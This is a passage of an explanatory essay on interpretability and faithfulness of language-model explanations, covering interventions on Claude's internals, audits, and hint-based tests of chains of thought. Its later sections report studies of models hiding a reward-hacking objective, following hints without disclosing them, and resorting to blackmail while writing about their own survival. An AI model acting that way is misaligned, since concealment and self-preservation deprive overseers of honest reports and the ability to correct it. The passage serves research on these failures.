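2. Run the model on another input, the base, but replace the corresponding value with the recorded one.
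3. Let the model finish, and compare its output with its normal output for the base.

Suppose the base is Sara's application and the source is Omar's. Omar has an income of 50,000 and savings of 40,000, so all three programs the lender might be using would approve him. An auditor copies the intermediate value from his run into hers.

| Program | Value for Sara | Value for Omar | Decision on Sara with Omar's value |
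|---|---|---|---|
| Add and compare | 80,000 | 90,000 | Approved, since 90,000 is above 84,000 |
| Subtract and compare | 24,000 | 34,000 | Refused, since her savings of 20,000 don't cover 34,000 |
| Look up a table | 12,000,080,000 | 10,000,090,000 | Approved, since the program reads Omar's entry |

One experiment distinguishes the adding program from the subtracting program, which no number of queries could do. It does not distinguish adding from looking up a table, but another change does. If the auditor lowers Sara's stored value by 21,000, the adding program holds 59,000 and refuses her. The table program holds 12,000,059,000, which is the entry number for an income of 59,999 and savings of 199,001, so it approves her.

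Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a similar swap on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have memorised this answer, or it might have first identified the state as Texas. To find out, the researchers suppressed the internal units that represented Texas and activated units for California, which they had identified using a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

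Changing Claude's internal representation of the state while leaving "Dallas" in the prompt showed that Claude used an intermediate step. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt would also have produced "Sacramento", but a model that had memorised an answer for each city would have done the same. Claude also showed signs of using a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the intermediate step.

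### When an algorithm describes a network

Interchange interventions can also test whether a simple algorithm describes a network's computation. The computer scientist Atticus Geiger and his co-workers developed this idea, called *causal abstraction*. The test requires an *alignment*, which matches each variable in the algorithm to an internal state of the network.

Let M be the network, A the algorithm, and H the state that corresponds to a variable V. Write M(b; H ← s) for the network's output when it runs on base b with H copied from its run on source s, and A(b; V ← s) for the algorithm's output after the equivalent swap. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, as far as these swaps are concerned, if

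M(b; H ← s) = A(b; V ← s)

for every b and s. If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, the two must also agree when we swap any combination of them. When b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the equation says only that the network and the algorithm give the same output. Agreement on inputs and outputs is therefore a special case of causal abstraction, and all the other cases require internal access.

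Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree. Suppose the auditor thinks the lender's program adds and compares, and tests this on Sara, Omar and a third applicant, Lin, with an income of 80,000 and savings of 10,000. The three applicants give six pairs in which the base and source differ. If the program really adds, it will agree with her hypothesis on all six. If it subtracts, and she treats the remainder as the sum, it will agree on only three. For example, Sara is approved with Lin's remainder of 4,000, as the hypothesis predicts, but not with Omar's 34,000.

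### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The lender's program stores its intermediate value in one place, but a neuron in a language model often takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a *replacement model*, which approximates Claude's activations using 30 million *features*, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs, and researchers label it by looking at text that activates it. For a particular prompt, they then draw a graph of which features influence which others, leading to the output.

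When Claude added 36 and 59, the graph showed two main pathways in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which led to "the sum is near 92". The other pathway computed the last digit by combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, which led to "the sum ends in 5". Claude answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

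The features in the middle of each pathway work like entries in an addition table. They are necessary because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Such a feature would add a contribution from each number and become active if the total was high enough. If it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it could not detect only sums of 5, because the contributions from these two pairs, taken together, equal those from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, and so it would also have to be active for at least one of those.

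The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it in Claude itself by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Doing this to the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact. Claude answered 98, as one might expect if it had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Claude answered 91, so the changes in the last digit are not fully understood. Disrupting the features for rough size changed the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway. These results suggest that the two pathways are largely modular in Woodward's sense.

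The same features also help with tasks that don't look like addition. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and Claude can fill in that year in a reference by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, Claude gave the year as 1998.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced its answer of 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, and that its method of adding developed separately during training.

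If the researchers had only been able to change the input, they could have tried all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. If Claude got them all right, the results would fit carrying, a memorised table and the two pathways equally well. Mistakes might have helped, but they could easily have misled the researchers. An answer of 85 instead of 95 would have the right last digit and the wrong size, which could mean that Claude works these out separately, but a child who forgets to carry the 1 makes the same mistake. Timing would probably not have helped, because a model like Claude puts every sum through the same layers.

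Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the examples they publish are its successes. They also acknowledge that the replacement model is imperfect and that the graphs do not show what determines which earlier words Claude draws on. Their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and interventions, so they place most weight on changes in Claude's final answers, such as 98 and 1998. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that understanding what the method finds takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

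### The case for looking for mechanisms

Kästner and Crook think XAI needs more work of this kind. They suggest studying complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, because training rather than design determines how a network's parts work together. In their view, investigators should look for patterns in a network's activity, break its abilities into simpler ones, locate each one in the network, and test their conclusions by experiment.

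Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. If someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP could classify the apple as a phone. A heat map would highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers looked inside the network and found neurons that responded to both images and written words. This explained the mistake and made it easy to predict others like it. Kästner and Crook think such predictions matter for safety because nobody can test a system on every input it might receive. An auditor with black-box access could also have discovered the mistake, but only if she had thought to put labels on objects.

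Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes three stages in the search for mechanisms. *Decomposition* divides a system into parts and operations, *localisation* matches the operations to the parts, and *recomposition*, which is optional, puts them back together in a working model. Researchers at OpenAI, whose work Rabiza cites, applied all three stages to the part of an image network that detects curves. They worked out how it detects them, then built their own curve detector by setting the weights by hand. Their detector worked, which shows that the steps they had identified are enough to detect curves. They also needed evidence from the original network to show that it takes these steps.

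One objection is that a network may not have parts in the sense mechanists require. Rabiza assumes that a network's neurons are abstractions of components in the computer's hardware. Buijsman, who regards models as mathematical objects, would presumably disagree. The dispute makes little difference to the experiments, because replacing a value partway through a calculation has the same effect on the result whether or not we call the value a part.

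Others doubt that the search will produce explanations people can use. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that it may be impossible to compress a model's huge number of parameters into an account short enough for a person to understand. They would rather study high-level patterns in a model's activity. Lindsey and colleagues partly support this worry, saying that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe Claude's mechanisms faithfully. But they predicted the effects of several interventions from much simpler graphs, so a partial account can be useful. Supporters of *pragmatic interpretability* judge methods by measurable results instead of by whether they explain how a model works.

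### More than one explanation

Access to a model's internal states does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and co-authors studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as logical operations in more than 500 ways.

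Some of these interpretations disagree about what happens inside the network. For example, one way to compute "exclusive or" is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. If both inputs are 1, both checks in the first method come out "yes" and both in the second come out "no", yet both methods output 0. Méloux and co-authors also started with an algorithm and looked for internal states that matched it. They found that several algorithms could fit one network, and that one algorithm could fit it in several places. They suggest that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control the network, but that anyone who thinks understanding requires a unique explanation needs stricter tests.

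A further problem is that researchers choose the alignment. The subtracting program failed the auditor's test when she treated its remainder as the sum. But she could instead use the remainder and the savings together, and calculate the sum as

84,000 − remainder + savings

For Sara, this gives 84,000 − 24,000 + 20,000 = 80,000. If the auditor copies both values from Omar's run, the program approves Sara, as the adding hypothesis predicts. All six swaps now agree with that hypothesis, although the program still subtracts and the addition takes place in the auditor's formula.

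*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and co-authors, proves a general version of this result. If researchers may use any alignment, however complicated, they can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. Sutter and co-authors demonstrated this using language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a flexible enough alignment, swapping the models' internal states still gave results that perfectly matched those of an algorithm that completes them correctly.

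Most researchers therefore allow only linear alignments. This rules out the most extreme cases, but the auditor's misleading formula is linear too. The experiments on 36 + 59 are less vulnerable to this problem because Lindsey and colleagues trained their features to reproduce Claude's activations rather than to fit a theory of addition, and labelled the features before measuring the effects of changing them.

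### Parts that compensate for each other

Researchers often test whether a part matters by removing it, but this can mislead them if another part takes over, as the lender's backup program would. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and co-workers studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They identified the components that copy the right name to the output and switched them off. The model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other components that normally did little began to do the same job.

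Someone who knew only about the 5% fall might conclude that the first set of components hardly mattered. To see their contribution, a researcher has to switch off the backups as well or measure directly what each component adds to the output. A network can also compensate without a backup. Language models rescale their activations just before producing an output, so removing one contribution can make the others larger. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that this rescaling alone can offset up to 30% of a removed component's direct effect.

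A network that compensates for a disabled part may still have modular parts. Switching off the lender's main program changes what the backup does but not the rule the backup follows. But an investigator who does not know about the backup will misinterpret the result.

### What an intervention supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more about a model's internals than their evidence supports. They use Judea Pearl's "ladder" of three kinds of causal question, and apply it to language models that refuse harmful requests:

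- *Association*: do certain activations go along with refusals? If so, someone can predict refusals from them, but the model may not use them to decide.
- *Intervention*: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they affect refusals on the prompts tested. This does not show that they are the only mechanism, or that they would stop a new trick for getting round the model's safeguards.
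- *Counterfactual*: when a harmful request got through, would different activations have led to a refusal? The answer applies to that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the system works.

In most sciences, counterfactual questions are the hardest to answer because nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. With a deterministic program, investigators can repeat a run with the same input and change a single internal value to check any particular counterfactual directly. They still have to infer the effects of changes they haven't tried.

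The interventions on Claude's features as it computes 36 + 59 show that certain features affect its answer to that sum, but not that Claude uses the same two pathways for all sums or that no third pathway contributes.

Joshi and colleagues stress that what we can find out about a system depends on how we can interact with it. A magnetised iron filing can look and weigh the same as an unmagnetised one, and we need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, the auditor could tell the lender's three programs apart only by changing their internal values. Each new kind of interaction rules out more explanations, though someone studying a real network rarely starts with only three possible explanations.

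### What auditors gain from access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see inside the systems they assess. Black-box access prevents them from studying a system's components separately, and explanation methods that rely on queries are often unreliable. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause harmful outputs, which is usually more efficient than trial and error. They can also examine the model's activations and fine-tune it to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally doesn't show. The paper also calls for giving auditors information about how developers trained and tested the system. To reduce the risk of leaks, developers could let auditors run experiments through a restricted interface or at a secure site without giving them a copy of the weights.

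Anthropic later tested how much such access helps. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-workers trained a version of Claude to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's outputs during training. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this objective, to look for anything worrying. The three teams with the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. With only four teams, this is weak evidence about how much access helps in general, and the training data may have helped the successful teams as much as the weights did.

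Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model with this kind of hidden goal. They found that features representing the errors of reward models were active in every conversation between the model and a user, even on unrelated subjects. Anthropic says the model tended not to reveal its goal when asked directly.

Finding nothing suspicious inside a model, however, shows much less. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very probably miss important computations, so a clean result should lower suspicion only a little. Many investigators, such as outside regulators, will not be able to look inside the model at all. If a language model gives reasons for its answers, these investigators will have to test those reasons by changing the input.

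## Using input changes to test the reasons a language model gives

Language models can explain their own answers. A model generates such a *self-explanation* the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may sound convincing without describing how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but researchers found that it used a different method internally. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what led to the answer.

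Suppose the lender replaces its program with a language model, which refuses Sara and writes that her savings are too low and that her suburb played no part. An auditor with black-box access can test both claims by raising the savings and checking whether the decision changes, then restoring the savings and doing the same with the suburb. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated version, in which a model lists the words that mattered, a program replaces them with a placeholder, and the model answers again.

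If changing only the suburb gets Sara approved, the claim about her suburb is false. If the model refuses her again, the claim has passed one test, but the suburb might still matter in combination with another input, as race did for Alex.

The claim about savings is harder to confirm as an account of how the model decided. Even if higher savings lead to approval, the model may have decided in some other way and then written the reason a bank employee would usually give. An explanation can therefore pass every test of this kind without describing the steps the model carried out, although a change in the output can still refute a claim that a factor played no part.

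Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may approve an application on one run and refuse it on another. The auditor therefore has to repeat each question and compare how often each answer comes up.

### Influences that explanations leave out

Miles Turpin and co-workers developed this kind of test for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team gave prompts features that favoured a particular answer, such as the supposed opinion of an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their explanations did not mention the added features.

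Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example inspired by this work. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped only the candidates' genders. If gender had played no part, the model would still have chosen the 26-year-old about 74% of the time. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

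To measure such gaps, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept in a question. The *causal effect* is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. If p(y) is the original share of answer y and p′(y) is its new share, the effect of one change is

Σ p′(y) · ln(p′(y) / p(y))

which is zero if the shares stay the same. For the nurses' genders, it is 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, which for gender is zero. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts. It is high if the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answers, and negative if it mostly cites those that don't.

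In one of Matton and colleagues' questions, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but the model often picked the man who had asked for help. Ambiguity alone therefore can't account for its first answer. The researchers suspect that safety training makes models decline to judge people when a question mentions their social group. This is plausible, but changing the question does not test whether safety training is the cause.

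| Model | Average faithfulness, 30 questions on social bias | Average faithfulness, 30 medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The ranking is uncertain because each score has a wide margin of error. GPT-3.5's score of 0.75, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1. The individual cases are more informative. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, the concept with the largest effect on Claude's answers was her mental state on arrival. Claude never mentioned this in its explanations, but it always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

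### Hints in exam questions

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, applied the test to *reasoning models*, which write out a long *chain of thought* before they answer. Some safety researchers hope to monitor this text for signs of deception or bias, but monitoring would be less useful if the text left out important influences on the answer.

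Chen and co-workers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a hint, and if the model switched to the hinted answer, they inferred that it had used the hint. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. According to Young, it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were probably not due to a lack of space. Rewarding models for correct answers increased disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

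Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | What the model was given | Share of influenced answers with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
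| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that appeared to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The answer that an automatic grader supposedly expected | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer supposedly taken from the key without permission | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted answer listed first | Not assessed |

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge may have accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

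The rates also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's other method first searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. With this method, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A search for phrases would miss that a model can mention the professor and still present its answer as the result of independent reasoning.

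Young also compared a single run with the hint to a single run without it. A model whose answer varies between runs might have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence from the hint to disclose. This makes the exact rates uncertain, though chance is unlikely to explain most of the 10,276 switches to one particular wrong answer.

A rough keyword count found signs that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation may be that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, the many users who see only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

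### When silence is not a denial

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A chain of thought compresses an enormous computation into a few paragraphs, so it can't mention everything that affected the answer.

If a model's explanation states that the professor's opinion played no part, a changed answer can prove it wrong, but an explanation that never mentions the professor makes no such claim to refute. Readers still reasonably expect an explanation to include the main reasons. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the woman as the man, whichever candidate was the woman, so an explanation that left out gender would mislead a job applicant even if every sentence in it were true.

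To show that some omissions are only gaps, Zaman and Srivastava had models answer the same questions many times. With the professor's hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts that led to the hinted answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its runs has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16, and a user normally sees one run. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava think this counts against their having merely picked out lucky runs, but a model that almost never mentions such hints would give the same result.

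The stronger argument is that a hint can influence a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. Testing this required changing the reasoning as well as the question.

### Changing the written reasoning

A language model generates text one token at a time, and before each new token it processes the prompt and everything it has written so far. Each sentence in a chain of thought therefore becomes an input to the computation that follows. An investigator who can supply the beginning of a chain of thought can change an intermediate step without access to the model's activations.

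Suppose the lender's system writes "The total is 80,000" and then reads that note before refusing Sara's application. The auditor changes the note to 90,000 and leaves the application unchanged. If the system now approves Sara, the written total affects its decision. If it still refuses her, it may not have used the total it wrote.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find out which sentences in a solution matter most to the final answer. They studied 20 solutions that a small version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote to ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model finish the solution 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it could write something else. They then compared the final answers, leaving out runs where the replacement meant much the same as the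 original.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect than calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the answer 20, multiplying the five base-16 digits by four binary digits each. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Questioning the method might reveal this mistake, but repeating the multiplication would not.

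The ranking depends on the test, however. When Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. They point out that a plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable, in which case the plan determines which calculation the model uses to get the answer.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that deleting a sentence often does not remove its idea, because the model may write the same idea again later. They therefore kept generating new continuations until the idea no longer appeared. They used this method on a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences and their content had almost no effect on how four models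 acted, whereas removing plans had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival were mostly rationalisations. The result counts against the idea that writing those sentences drove the blackmail. But the experiment removed only the words, and a tendency towards self-preservation could still shape the model's plans without appearing in the text.

They also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect, while similar ones that the model itself had generated at that point had much more, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. An edit may therefore fail because the new sentence did not fit its surroundings, rather than because the step was unimportant.

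To study hidden influences, Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of the original reasoning, and had it continue from there 100 times. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider its reasoning, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when a hint was present.

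Zaman and Srivastava found the same kind of indirect effect in other models. Reasoning that a model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer more likely, even when they added that reasoning to a question without the hint. So a chain of thought can contain steps that really lead to the answer but leave out why the model took those steps.

These experiments can provide positive evidence that a written step contributed to an answer, which narrows the gap between how well tests can refute a stated reason and how well they can confirm one. They cannot show how the model got from one sentence to the next. A sentence can also affect the answer without doing so through its stated meaning. The professor's hint, for example, biased the answers through sentences that seemed to be about the question.

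### Counterfactuals that models give about themselves

An auditor can ask a model which change to the input would have altered its answer, instead of asking for its reasons. She can check the reply by submitting the changed input in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models this way in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). They used three simplified tasks, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could query the models on all of them and find the nearest real counterfactual in every case.

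When asked for any counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked, but it was often far from the original. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 always worked. Yet when o3 had to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house allowed in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Anyone could have guessed that this change would work without knowing how the model decides, just as anyone could have guessed that Sara would have got the loan with an income of 200,000.

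When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the nearest counterfactual only about 15% of the time. In one model tested with 50 versions of the income question, 91% of the failed counterfactuals failed every time, so random variation was not the main cause of these failures.

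Larger models may be better at finding edits that change their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from two older families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Larger models also focused their edits more on words that people had marked as important.

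Both results could reflect a better understanding of the task. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review should change the classification given by almost any competent classifier, including the model that made the edit. Asking models to identify the key words first made their edits smaller and closer to what people had marked, but did not consistently make the edits more likely to change the model's classification. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to people without becoming more accurate about the model. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such counterfactuals are useful evidence about behaviour but do not give direct access to a model's internal reasoning.

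### Predicting a model from its explanations

A faithful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a question that GPT-4 had answered and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. With GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the new question, but a persuasive detail could lead someone to abandon a correct guess. Other language models gained much more from the explanations than people did.

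The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models tried to predict their answers to 7,000 altered questions, with and without the explanations. To score an explanation, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

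(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3. Every model's explanations raised accuracy on average, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37.

However, about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so the men died either way. The stated principle cannot explain both choices. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may explain some reversals. But in the two models that Mayne and colleagues checked, randomness accounted for at most about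 a third of the shortfall from a perfect score.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, and that their explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the models' inputs and outputs.

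The first conclusion may be right, but the advantage could have a more ordinary source. A model that gives age great weight when it diagnoses heart disease may also do so when it writes about heart disease, without having observed its own earlier computation. The second conclusion goes too far because the other models could not query the model they were explaining. An auditor who could query it would submit the altered questions and see the answers that the predictors were trying to guess.

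Accurate predictions are good evidence for an explanation's claims about which inputs matter, but much weaker evidence for its claims about the steps the model follows. A model that wrote, "I add income and savings and approve totals of 84,000 or more," could earn a perfect score of 1 even if it reached its decisions by subtracting, as the lender's program does.
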